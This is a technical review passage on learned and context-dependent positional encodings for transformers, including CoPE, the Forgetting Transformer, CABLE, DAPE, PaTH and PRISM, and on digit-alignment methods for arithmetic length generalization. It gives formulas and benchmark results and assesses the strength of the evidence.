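Golovneva and colleagues' method, CoPE, lets each head choose which tokens to count. (A clipped version of RoPE, mentioned earlier, has the same name.) For each query, CoPE gives every visible token a gate between 0 and 1, and the distance to token j is the sum of the gates from j to the current token i:

g(i, m) = σ(qᵢ · kₘ)

p(i, j) = Σₘ g(i, m), for m from j to i

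The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If every gate is 1, p is the ordinary token distance plus one. If the gates are close to 1 only at full stops, p counts sentences. The example below uses invented gate values and measures distance from "bark", the last of six tokens.

| Token | Gate | Token distance | Sentence distance p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.01 | 5 | 2.00 |
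| . | 0.98 | 4 | 1.99 |
| Listen | 0.01 | 3 | 1.01 |
| . | 0.98 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Dogs | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| bark | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

A head can now find the previous sentence by attending to distances near 1. If "Listen" were replaced with a 50-word sentence, the new words would have token distances from 3 to 52 but sentence distances from 1.01 to 1.50.

CoPE learns a vector e for each whole number and mixes the two nearest vectors when p falls between them. It adds the result to the key:

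s(i, j) = qᵢ · (kⱼ + e[p(i, j)])

The gates reuse the query-key products that attention already computes. The main extra work is multiplying each query by the position vectors, and capping p keeps the number of vectors small. Golovneva and colleagues used a cap of 64 for texts of 1,024 tokens, and perplexity was no worse with a cap of 16. In a variant with separate keys for the gates, some heads learned to focus on the current paragraph or section of a Wikipedia article.

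### Penalties that add up token by token

The Forgetting Transformer gives every token a forget gate, which reduces the weight of everything before it. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, compute the gate from the token's vector and add up the logarithms of the gates between two tokens:

fₗ = σ(w · xₗ + c)

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Σₗ ln fₗ, for l from j + 1 to i

A gate adds almost no penalty when it is near 1 and a large one when it is near 0. With gates of 0.99 at words and 0.05 at full stops, the penalties in the example above would be 0.01 for "Dogs", 3.02 for "Listen" and 6.02 for "Wait". *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) describes this as selective exponential decay. If every gate in a head has the same fixed value e⁻ᵐ, the penalty is m(i − j), the same as in ALiBi.

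Each head needs only one extra vector w and one extra number c. The model keeps a running total of the logarithms and calculates any penalty by subtracting one total from another. Lin and colleagues trained their version at 30,000 tokens per second, compared with 38,000 for a standard transformer, and attribute the gap to less optimised code.

CABLE (context-aware biases for length extrapolation) also adds up a contribution from each token. Veisi, Amirzadeh and Mansourian (2025), in *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation*, use two learned vectors per head, u and v:

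b(i, j) = −softplus(v · xᵢ) · Σₗ ReLU(u · xₗ), for l from j + 1 to i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so some tokens can add no distance. Softplus is always positive and lets the current token strengthen or weaken the whole penalty. The formula in the paper has no minus sign, but the text describes a penalty that grows with distance. CABLE trains as fast as ALiBi and somewhat more slowly than RoPE. In Veisi and colleagues' tests, it generates text faster than ALiBi because it can store the running totals.

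### Changing how tokens match

DAPE (data-adaptive positional encoding) starts from an existing bias such as ALiBi, KERPLE or FIRE and adjusts it with a small neural network. In the version of Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *DAPE*, the score is

s(i, j) = a(i, j) + b(i, j) + f(a(i, j), b(i, j))

where a is the content score, b the original bias and f the network. The network has two layers and 32 hidden units, and it processes the scores and biases of all heads in a layer together. It can therefore reduce the penalty on a distant token whose content matches well. With KERPLE as the starting bias, DAPE added 18% to the running time of a model with 350 million parameters and 8% at 6.7 billion.

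Token-aware phase attention makes the score a wave whose speed depends on the two tokens. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, split each query and key into halves. One pair of halves gives a content score a, the other gives a number c, and the two combine as

s(i, j) = a · cos(2π · c · |i − j|^α)

If c is zero, the cosine is 1 and distance has no effect on that pair of tokens. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the angle grows slowly with distance. As the distance increases from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, the factor |i − j|^α rises only from 2.46 to 3.03. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the average score over all token pairs approaches zero with distance, while individual pairs can still have high scores. The method took 19% to 28% longer to run than ordinary attention.

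PaTH, introduced in *PaTH Attention* (2025), changes the query step by step as it passes each token on the way back to the key:

s(i, j) = kⱼ · (Hⱼ₊₁ ⋯ Hᵢ qᵢ), with Hₜ = I − βₜ wₜwₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Token t supplies a direction wₜ of length 1 and a strength βₜ between 0 and 2. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 1), so their score is 2. If a token between them has direction (1, 0) and strength 1, it removes the first entry's contribution, and the score falls to 1. If its strength is close to 2, it flips the sign of that contribution, and the score falls to about 0. A second token with the same direction and strength flips the sign back, and the score returns to about 2.

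Because reversals can cancel out, PaTH can track a state that changes through the text, such as the value of a variable. *PaTH Attention* proves that even a one-layer PaTH model can solve a state-tracking problem that ordinary transformers cannot, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. PaTH's computation grows with text length at about the same rate as that of ordinary attention, and it was only modestly slower than RoPE in tests with 64-entry heads. Larger heads require more computation, and low-precision arithmetic can make training unstable unless β is kept away from 2.

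### Perplexity beyond the training length

All six methods keep perplexity lower on long inputs than the encodings they were compared with. The table gives examples from three of the studies. These studies used different texts, so the perplexities can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Parameters | Training length | Test length | Perplexity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPE with ALiBi | 125 million | 512 | 8,192 | 3.82 | ALiBi, 4.54 |
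| DAPE with KERPLE | 125 million | 128 | 8,192 | 5.00 | KERPLE, 31.9 |
| CABLE | 334 million | 1,024 | 15,360 | 15.4 | ALiBi, 17.5 |
| Token-aware phase attention | 7 billion | 8,192 | 32,768 | 123 | YaRN, 16,342 |
| The same, after further training | 7 billion | 32,768 | 65,536 | 11.8 | YaRN, 1,963 |

Zheng and colleagues scored only the last 256 tokens of each input, so every prediction had a long context. KERPLE did much worse in their tests than in its original ones, so the size of DAPE's advantage over it depends partly on the set-up. DAPE's advantage over ALiBi is smaller, but it also appeared in a model with 350 million parameters, where DAPE had a perplexity of 3.57 and ALiBi 4.21.

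CABLE's perplexity fell from 16.5 at its training length to 15.3 at 4,096 tokens, then stayed level. A model that did not use text further back would show the same pattern.

The baseline perplexities in the comparison with token-aware phase attention look too high. Wang and colleagues report 5,872 with position interpolation at twice the training length, almost the same as without it (5,878), whereas perplexity in the original tests of position interpolation stayed below 20 even at four times the training length. So the results for token-aware phase attention itself are more informative than its lead over the baselines.

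Golovneva and colleagues tested CoPE by training models with 124 million parameters on WikiText-103. With a training length of 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 23.5 for CoPE and 23.8 for a baseline that learns one vector per distance. CoPE also did better on longer inputs, even when the baseline clipped distances at the training length, and the gap widened when the training length was only 512 tokens.

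Lin and colleagues trained a Forgetting Transformer of 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens and tested it on texts of up to 65,536. Its loss was lower than a RoPE model's both within and beyond the training length. *PaTH Attention* reports results for models of the same size trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. The perplexity of the Forgetting Transformer and of PaTH-FoX, which combines the two methods, stayed stable up to 64,000 tokens. PaTH alone was stable up to 32,000 tokens and then gradually got worse, while RoPE failed soon after 4,096.

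### Retrieval and task accuracy

The same models' performance drops much more on tests that score whether the answer is correct. The table shows average scores on RULER and on a phone-book test, where the question can be about any entry in a long list. All models had a training length of 4,096.

| Model | RULER, 4,096 | RULER, 8,192 | RULER, 16,384 | Phone book, 4,096 | Phone book, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
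| RoPE | 35.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 15.6 | 0 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 41.6 | 29.5 | 4.9 | 38.5 | 17.7 |
| PaTH | 44.6 | 34.8 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 0 |
| PaTH-FoX | 42.3 | 34.0 | 22.6 | 93.8 | 66.6 |

At four times the training length, the Forgetting Transformer maintains its perplexity, but its RULER score falls by almost nine-tenths. PaTH's RULER score falls by over half. Both still do far better than unmodified RoPE. PaTH-FoX shows that forgetting and state tracking can complement each other.

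Token-aware phase attention has the best retrieval result beyond the training length. After further training on 32,768-token texts, the 7-billion-parameter model found a single needle in 96 of 100 texts of about 64,000 tokens, while models using RoPE, position interpolation or YaRN found it in none. But finding a single needle is an easy test, and these texts were only about twice the training length.

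Veisi and colleagues tested CABLE in BERT, a model whose tokens attend in both directions. They trained the base-size version on sequences of up to 512 tokens, fine-tuned it for search and measured how well it ranked long documents. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and rises when relevant documents appear higher among the first ten results.

| Input length | CABLE | ALiBi | RoPE | Sinusoidal |
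|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| 2,048 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 4,096 | 21.4 | 18.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 24.6 | 22.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 25.1 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

A learned table of positions scored 10.4 at 512 tokens and could not process longer inputs. CABLE clearly benefits from inputs 32 times longer than those in training, gaining 10.1 points. But ALiBi gained 9.4, so most of the improvement doesn't come from adapting to the text. The improvement also doesn't require attention across thousands of tokens, because a search model can build its summary of a document from many local passages.

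Zheng and colleagues tested DAPE on 14 of the algorithmic tasks that Ruoss and colleagues had used for randomised positions. They trained with a length of 40 for 200,000 steps and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Guessing | ALiBi | With DAPE | KERPLE | With DAPE | FIRE | With DAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50 | 73.5 | 100.0 | 57.5 | 99.6 | 73.9 | 100 |
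| Modular arithmetic, simple | 20 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 21.8 | 24.5 | 21.1 | 24.5 |
| Parity | 50 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| Cycle navigation | 20 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 29.5 | 34.5 | 28.4 | 27.5 |
| Stack manipulation | 50 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 72.0 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 71.1 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 76.4 |
| Modular arithmetic | 20 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 24.8 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
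| Solve an equation | 20 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 22.4 |
| Duplicate a string | 50 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 69.0 | 72.7 |
| Find the missing symbol | 50 | 74.2 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 87.6 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Odd positions first | 50 | 59.9 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| Add binary numbers | 50 | 54.7 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Square root | 50 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
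| Sort symbols | 20 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

DAPE raised the average by 4.2 points with ALiBi, 6.2 with KERPLE and 4.3 with FIRE. Nearly half of each gain came from even pairs, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols are the same. Only even pairs and sorting reached 90%.

These figures measure accuracy per symbol rather than exact match, so guessing scores 20% or 50%, depending on the task. If a model got each symbol of a reversed string right 76.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would reverse a 41-symbol string correctly about once in 60,000 attempts. Randomised positions scored higher on several of the same tasks, although those scores were the best of many runs.

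CoPE's results on artificial tasks are much stronger. In selective copying, a two-layer model had to copy 256 symbols while skipping blanks. Golovneva and colleagues trained it with 256 blanks and tested it with 128 and 512. CoPE's error was 0% in both tests, and RoPE's was 100%. In a counting task, the model had to report how many times a program had increased a variable since last resetting it. When irrelevant commands were twice as frequent as in training, CoPE's error was again 0%, compared with 8.8% for an encoding that learns one vector per distance.

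### Totals that training did not reach

Adaptive distances may help because a static curve can be best on average over the training texts without being best for any one of them, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Lin and colleagues compared the alternatives in models of 360 million parameters and found that forget gates computed from each token always did better than gates learned once per head or fixed as in ALiBi. Adapting to the text therefore helps, but distances in long texts can still fall outside the range seen in training.

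If a training text of 1,024 tokens has 50 sentences, a similar text of 10,240 tokens has about 500, so the sentence count exceeds its training range by the same factor as the token count. With a cap of 64, CoPE has the same drawback as clipping, because it gives every sentence beyond the 64th the same position vector.

Small errors in the gates also add up. With the gates from the example, a sentence of 19 words and a full stop adds 1.17 to the count, so 50 such sentences count as 58.5. The excess depends on sentence length, which makes counts over long distances unreliable. PRISM, another learned position counter, makes the count probabilistic.

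CoPE's copying and counting tests required only counts that had occurred in training. The number of symbols to copy was always 256, and the variable never exceeded 10. The tests varied the number of irrelevant tokens between the relevant ones, so they are good evidence of generalisation across distances.

Even this success depends on the size of the model. In the flip-flop task, the model reads instructions to write, ignore or recall a bit, and must recall the last bit written. When tests contained more ignore instructions than training did, the error rate was 4.9% for a CoPE model with four layers, four heads and vectors of 256 entries, and 20.3% for a RoPE model. With vectors of 128 entries, the error rate was 33.2% for CoPE and 8.9% for RoPE. The results for the smaller models appear to come from single runs, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

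In the Forgetting Transformer, the total penalty keeps growing with distance unless the gates are extremely close to 1. To keep the penalty below 5 across 16,384 tokens, the average gate must be at least 0.9997. Across 65,536 tokens, the same limit requires 0.99992. Training on the shorter texts barely distinguishes between these values, yet a head with an average gate of 0.9997 has a penalty of about 20 at the longer distance. Like KERPLE's exponents, a learned gate can therefore suit the training length but not longer texts.

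Lin and colleagues varied the learning rate and the amount of training, and found that more training often made retrieval beyond the training length worse. They suggest that models gradually overfit to their training length. But their standard transformer was also sensitive to these settings, so the gates may not be the cause.

How well token-aware phase attention handles longer texts also depends on the training length. When the 7-billion-parameter model had been trained only on 8,192-token texts, its perplexity rose from 12.2 to 18.0 at twice that length. After 500 more steps on 32,768-token texts, doubling the length raised it only from 11.7 to 11.8. Doubling the distance increases the wave's angle by 7% in both cases, so unfamiliar angles alone don't explain the difference.

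DAPE's network receives the original bias as an input. ALiBi's bias takes unfamiliar values on long texts, while FIRE's always lies within a fixed range. But at 16 times the training length, DAPE did worse with FIRE (a perplexity of 5.71) than with ALiBi (3.82), so keeping the inputs in range was evidently not enough. Veisi and colleagues list CABLE's dependence on the variety of positional patterns in the training data as a limitation.

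A direct test would use texts of the training length that contain more full stops, or more of whatever else a head counts, than any training text. None of the experiments above did this. Apart from CoPE's artificial tasks, they mostly lengthened the whole text, so they can't separate the effect of unfamiliar totals from that of attention dilution.

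## PRISM: a learned, probabilistic position counter

In CoPE, small errors in the gates add up, so a long count can be very inaccurate. PRISM (Probabilistic Relative-position Implicit Superposition Model) keeps a probability for every possible count and corrects these probabilities at each token. Lee (2025) proposed it in *Position as Probability* as a relative encoding that a transformer learns from its training data. The paper reports accurate answers on inputs up to ten times longer than those in training, but only for small models on artificial tasks.

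### One step of the counter

A small recurrent network reads the text one token at a time and summarises the earlier tokens in 100 numbers. At each token, it outputs one probability for resetting the counter to zero and three more for raising it by one, lowering it by one or leaving it unchanged. The reset comes first, so the counter can return to zero and rise to one in the same step.

PRISM doesn't pick one of these outcomes. It stores a histogram h of P numbers that add up to 1, where h[k] is the probability that the count is k. For counts of 2 or more, the new value is

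h′[k] = (1 − reset) · (keep · h[k] + raise · h[k − 1] + lower · h[k + 1])

A reset moves probability from every count to count 0 or count 1. Suppose the count is certainly 1, the reset probability is 0.1, and the probabilities of raising and keeping the count are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability | New count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, then keep | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Reset, then raise | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
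| No reset, keep | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| No reset, raise | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 | 2 |

Counts 0, 1 and 2 now have probabilities of 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. PRISM then sharpens the histogram by raising every entry to a power γ and dividing by the new total. Each counter learns its own γ, starting from 2. Squaring gives 0.0001, 0.0324 and 0.6561, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.000, 0.047 and 0.953.

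The histogram saves much computation. With two reset outcomes and three movements per token, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences of outcomes after 20 tokens. PRISM merges the sequences that lead to the same count, so each step takes work proportional to P. P has to grow with the length of the text, so the total work grows with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention. But the counter must process tokens in order, while attention can process a whole training text at once.

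### Why the histogram needs sharpening

Repeated uncertain steps spread the probability over more and more counts. The same problem occurs in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), where a network's focus moves along an external memory according to a learned distribution over shifts. The focus disperses over time unless each shift is nearly certain. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) uses an update much like PRISM's, in which the focus shifts left, shifts right or stays, and a sharpening step then counteracts the dispersal. PRISM applies the idea to token positions and adds the reset.

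Lee gives the example of a counter that makes the right move with probability 0.99 at every token. Without sharpening, only about 60% of the probability is on the right path after 50 tokens. If the right move is always to raise the count and its probability is only 0.9, the average count after 100 tokens is 90, and the right count, 100, has a probability of about 0.00003.

Squaring the histogram after each step changes this completely. With the same probabilities, 0.9 for raising and 0.1 for keeping, the right count holds about 98.4% of the probability however long the text gets. To see why, let x be the probability of being one count behind, divided by the probability of the right count. If there are no resets, one step and one squaring turn x into

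x′ = (x + keep / raise)²

With keep / raise = 1/9, x settles at about 0.016. At each step, some probability falls one position behind, and squaring removes most of it before the next step.

This correction fails when keep / raise is above 1/4, which means a raise probability below 0.8, because x then never settles and the count starts to lag. At a raise probability of 0.79, the most likely count is still right after 20 tokens but one too low after 21, and the lag keeps growing. A model trained on 10-token strings could therefore learn a counter that works at every training length but fails at somewhat longer ones, much as KERPLE can learn an exponent that suits only short texts. However, training may well push the raise probability far above 0.8. In Lee's model for copying strings, the trained counters gave raising a high probability and seldom reset or went down.

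Sharpening also removes real uncertainty. Lee proves that n sharpenings, with no other updates between them, raise the original probabilities to the power γⁿ. Suppose a token leaves a 40% chance that the counter should have reset, and every later step moves both possible counts in the same way. With γ = 2, the probability of a reset falls to 31% after one sharpening, 16% after two, 4% after three and 0.15% after four. At the starting value of γ, an ambiguity lasts only a few tokens, although the paper presents preserving uncertainty as a feature of PRISM. A value closer to 1 preserves the ambiguity for longer but corrects errors less strongly.

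### From counts to attention scores

PRISM gives each count k the vector f(k) of sine and cosine values that the original transformer used for position k. It then mixes these vectors according to the histogram:

e = Σₖ h[k] f(k)

Lee rejects the simpler option of averaging the counts first. If the count is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the average is 5, which is certainly wrong, while the mixed vector partly matches both 0 and 10. Mixing also makes the fast waves fade when the count is uncertain. With counts 0 and 3 equally likely, the fastest wave shrinks to 7% of its usual size, while the slowest ones hardly change, so an uncertain counter still gives a rough position.

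A head normally has four counters, and each of them has separate histograms for queries and keys. Leaving out constant factors, the attention score is

s(i, j) = μ (qᵢ · kⱼ) + (1 − μ) Σ꜀ α꜀ (e꜀(i) · e′꜀(j))

Here e꜀(i) comes from the query histogram of counter c at token i, and e′꜀(j) from its key histogram at token j. The head learns a non-negative strength α꜀ for each counter and a number μ between 0 and 1 that balances content against position.

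The position part is largest when the query's count equals the key's count. In the copying task, the model reads "8349216=" and must write the same digits again. The key counter can number the input digits from 0 to 6, while the query counter resets to 0 at the equals sign. The query count then matches the first digit, and each digit the model writes moves the match one place to the right. To reverse the string, the query counter can count down instead.

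For two definite counts, the position part of the score depends only on their difference. Matching 80 with 80 gives the same value as matching 5 with 5, which is a good reason to expect PRISM to work on longer strings. PRISM also keeps the position vectors separate from the token vectors, so unfamiliar counts don't get mixed into the representation of content.

Attention dilution should be small, too. On a scale where equal counts have a similarity of 1, counts that differ by one have a similarity of about 0.97, and counts that differ by ten about 0.68. A head therefore needs a large α to tell neighbours apart. If it multiplies the similarity by 200, a token one count away gets 0.4% of the matching token's weight, and a token ten counts away gets almost none. Extra tokens with distant counts then barely affect the result, provided the recurrent network still produces the right counts on the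 longer input.

PRISM is easier to understand as a learned numbering that shows which items correspond than as a distance. Lee describes the counts as a learned distance that satisfies the axioms of a metric, but after a reset two different tokens can have the same count and so a distance of zero, which a metric doesn't allow. Shared counts help with addition because, if the counter resets at the plus sign, the units digits of both numbers get the same count, and so do the tens digits. Index hints also show which items correspond, but a person puts them into the text.

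The paper also overstates its case when it says that multiplying the probabilities in two tokens' histograms gives the exact distribution of the distance between them. This is true only if the two counts are independent. Suppose the count at the first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the count at the second is always one higher. The distance is exactly 1, but the formula gives 1 a probability of only 50%, with 25% each for 0 and 2. The attention score combines the histograms in the same way. Sharpening makes the error small in practice, because it leaves most histograms with nearly all their probability on one count.

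### The copy branch

Raising or lowering the count changes it by only one per token, and a reset always returns it to the start, but some tasks need a jump to another position. In one of Lee's tasks, given the input "5839472,3=", the model must find the 3 in the string and copy everything from there on, producing "39472". The query counter has to start at 2, the zero-based position of the 3, and this starting point varies between examples.

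The optional copy branch makes such jumps possible. An attention calculation over the earlier tokens gives a probability for jumping to each position, and another for not jumping at all. The new histogram, before sharpening, is

h_new[k] = p(no jump) · h′[k] + p(jump to k)

In the example, a high-confidence jump to 2 puts nearly all the probability on 2, and the counter can then rise by one with each digit the model writes.

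Lee switched the copy branch on for one in five query counters in three tasks, which were copying from a chosen digit, string reversal, and SCAN, where a model translates commands such as "walk around left thrice" into actions. The matching key counters were fixed to rise by one at every token, so they held ordinary absolute positions. Making them learnable did not change extrapolation on reversal, but the paper excludes the other two tasks from that finding. The results on those two tasks therefore partly reflect the use of fixed absolute positions.

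### Tasks and results

Lee trained a separate five-layer transformer for each task. Most had one PRISM layer, placed before the first transformer layer. The models for two tasks, stack manipulation and listing the digits in odd positions first, also had a second PRISM layer before the fourth transformer layer.

| Task | Longest training input | Copy branch |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers, writing out each step | 10 digits | Off |
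| Copy a string | 10 or 40 tokens | Off |
| Copy from a chosen digit | 5 or 10 tokens | On |
| Reverse a string | 40 tokens | On |
| List digits in odd places, then those in even places | 40 tokens | Off |
| Apply a series of changes to a stack | 40 tokens | Off |
| Set out a long multiplication | 9 digits per number | Off |
| Translate SCAN commands, writing out each part | SCAN's shorter examples | On |

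The paper reports most accuracies only in charts. In the text, Lee reports success at adding 20-digit numbers after training on 10 digits, and at copying or reversing 100-token strings after training on 10. The chart for reversal, however, gives a training length of 40, which would make the test strings only 2.5 times as long as the training strings. The headline claim of ten times the training length fits copying, but the stated result for addition is only twice the training length. In a 150-token reversal example, the attention pattern kept the sparse structure it had at 40 tokens.

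Scoring required an exact match on the written steps and the final full stop as well as the result. To add two 20-digit numbers in the paper's format, the model must get all 121 output tokens right. Requiring the model to stop at the right point matters because *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) found that earlier models counted their own outputs to decide when to stop, and that this limited their extrapolation.

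PRISM needed neither index hints nor the number of computing steps, which some looped transformers require, but the data format helped somewhat. In the addition task, the units digit comes first, and each written step contains one digit from each number, the carry and the resulting digit. Much of the remaining work is finding the next pair of digits, which suits a position counter well.

The task that the paper's abstract calls multiplication doesn't require the model to multiply. For 675 × 1259, the model has to list the digits 1, 2, 5 and 9 with their place values. It gets 1000 from 1259 by changing the first digit to 1 and the others to 0, then does the same with 259, 59 and 9 to get 100, 10 and 1. It never calculates a partial product or adds anything up. Success would show that PRISM can keep track of its position while it copies ever shorter parts of a number.

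### How strong the evidence is

Lee posted the study in June 2025 as a working paper and promised code, more baselines and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) in a second version. Eighteen months later, there appears to be no second version, released code or independent replication.

The missing baselines are the most serious gap. Lee compared PRISM only with a transformer that used sinusoidal absolute positions, shifted by random offsets in training. Lee justifies this by citing earlier studies and saying that most encodings in them performed about as well as absolute ones. But in one of those studies, by Ruoss and colleagues, randomised positions did far better than ordinary encodings at reversing strings. Several of Lee's other tasks also resemble tasks in that study, so randomised positions were an obvious method to include.

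In place of such a test, the paper reprints an attention map from Ruoss and colleagues for 150-token reversal and describes it as showing no coherent pattern. According to the original caption, which the paper reproduces, the randomised relative encoding keeps its pattern at this length, while the pattern breaks down for the ordinary relative encoding.

The baseline also lacks PRISM's recurrent network. Such a network can learn to track position by itself, so some of the improvement may come from it rather than from the histogram. Lee constrained the recurrent weights to keep the network stable, and found that further constraining their size improved extrapolation on several tasks, so the network evidently matters. Lee says PRISM can extrapolate on many tasks without it, but reports no results to show this. A transformer with the same recurrent network and an ordinary position encoding would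 have been a fairer comparison.

Comparisons with older methods that move attention by learned steps would also have been informative. The model in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* extrapolated better than its predecessors, but not perfectly on harder tasks. *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization* (2023) reports that this model struggles to reverse strings, even though it can represent the right attention pattern in theory. If PRISM's result on reversal holds up, it would be an advance on that work, because PRISM learned the pattern in training.

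Lee selected scores in a way that makes them look better than a typical model's. Lee trained the model for up to 150,000 steps, tested it every 1,000 steps, and reported the average of its three best accuracies. A model that scored 95% at three checkpoints and 20% at all the others would appear in the charts at 95%. Accuracy beyond the training length often swings between checkpoints, and a user could find the good ones only by testing on long examples. The 10% bands around each line in the charts are a fixed margin and don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Lee also chose the number of PRISM layers and the copy branch separately for each task, which may have raised the scores further.

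The histogram's fixed size limits how high PRISM can count. In the paper's algorithm, probability that would move past the last count, P − 1, stays there. In a string with more than P tokens, many tokens would therefore get the same count, as with clipping, unless the counter reset along the way. An engineer could probably enlarge P after training, because the update rule and the sinusoidal formula are the same for every count. That would remove the need to know the longest input in advance, but the paper doesn't test it.

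All eight tasks use digits or simple made-up commands, where symbols such as "+" and "=" mark obvious places to reset the counter. Ordinary text has no such obvious markers, and Lee did not test PRISM on language modelling or on retrieval from long documents.

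## Alignments and step counts supplied from outside the model

PRISM has to learn from examples which tokens in an input correspond to each other. Most researchers who work on arithmetic supply this information themselves, as extra symbols in the text or as position labels that follow a fixed rule. Others supply the number of steps in a calculation. Some of the resulting models handle inputs five or six times as long as any in training, but the researchers have to know the task's structure in advance.

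### Matching digits in a sum

Studies of addition usually write numbers backwards, with the units digit first, so that a model can produce its answer one column at a time and carry as it goes. In this format, 653 + 274 = 927 becomes 356+472=729. To write the tens digit of the answer, the model needs the tens digits of both numbers, which are eight and four places back. For two n-digit numbers, these distances are 2n + 2 and n + 1, so they grow from 42 and 21 for 20-digit numbers to 202 and 101 for 100-digit numbers. Even with an encoding that worked at every distance, the model would still have to determine which distance applies.

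Models doing addition often add the wrong digits. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained models on sums of up to 10 digits and found that on 11-digit sums the models often added digits next to the right ones. Writing each pair of digits together in the input didn't help, because the errors then moved to neighbouring places in the answer. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so carrying was not the main difficulty.

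The table shows three ways of giving matching digits the same label.

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 4 | 7 | 2 | = | 7 | 2 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Index hints | a | b | c | | a | b | c | | a | b | c |
| Abacus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Position coupling (digits only) | 1 | 2 | 3 | | 1 | 2 | 3 | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

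Index hints are markers in the text itself, so the sum becomes a3b5c6+a4b7c2=a7b2c9. After writing the b in the answer, the model can look for the two earlier b's and read the digits that follow them. Because it matches by content, this in principle works at any distance. However, hints double the length of the answer and the computation needed to produce it, as McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*.

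Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with reversed digits, randomised positions and FIRE. They trained ten models on numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. The best models with other encodings got visibly worse beyond 60 digits. Without hints, no encoding generalised, and models with FIRE or no position encoding did badly even on 40-digit sums. The hints in each training example were consecutive markers from a list of 102, so the markers needed for a 100-digit sum had all occurred in training.

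Success varied widely between training runs. The ten FIRE models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy within the training length, but on longer sums McLeish and colleagues report results ranging from near perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Accuracy also fluctuated between checkpoints of the same run. Zhou and colleagues tried three sets of initial weights with five data orders each, and found that changing the order made a large difference for some weights and little for others. Hints and FIRE make it possible for a model to learn a procedure for long sums, but models don't reliably learn it, and tests within the training length can't be used to tell whether they have.

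Abacus embeddings supply the labels as learned vectors instead of text. A fixed rule numbers the digits within each number, and the model adds the vector for each label to the token's vector. PRISM's counters have to learn this kind of numbering. Labels that don't appear in training have no trained vectors, so McLeish and colleagues start the numbering at a random value from 1 to 100 in training and at 1 in testing. With 20-digit numbers, the training labels reach 119, or 120 if the answer has an extra digit.

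After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the models got up to 99% of 100-digit sums exactly right. McLeish and colleagues report generalisation to numbers of up to 120 digits, which is about the limit of the trained labels, although a wider range of starting values moves this limit. A standard transformer with Abacus averaged 92.9% on sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits and including sums of numbers of different lengths, while a version that applied the same layers repeatedly and added the input again each time averaged 99.1%. Both figures are means of three runs, so they are more representative than a best-of-ten result.

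Position coupling (Cho et al., 2024) is similar, but uses the shared label as the token's position number. Lee puts its accuracy at about 95% on sums five times as long as those in training. A later method trains the model to predict these labels along with the next token, so the labels must be supplied in the training data but not at test time.

Labels work well for addition because a digit's place in its number determines which other digits it lines up with. McLeish and colleagues also used Abacus for multiplication and sorting. But no comparable rule could give each term in a contract the same label as its definition. Lee argues that methods of this kind fail when the pattern of landmarks changes.

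### Aligning by content

Hard-ALiBi doesn't label corresponding tokens, but it gives the model a way to find them. Jelassi and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for copying. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, give its bias at distance t as

b(t) = 0 if t < m, and −∞ otherwise

A head with this bias attends only to the latest m tokens, including the current one. The limit m differs between heads, and some heads have no limit.

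The short-range heads add information about the few preceding tokens to each token's vector. An unrestricted head can then find where the same few tokens occurred earlier and copy whatever came next. Long inputs introduce no new distances for the short-range heads, and the unrestricted heads have no distance bias. According to Lee, a model trained on 50-token inputs copied more than 95% of 1,000-token strings without error.

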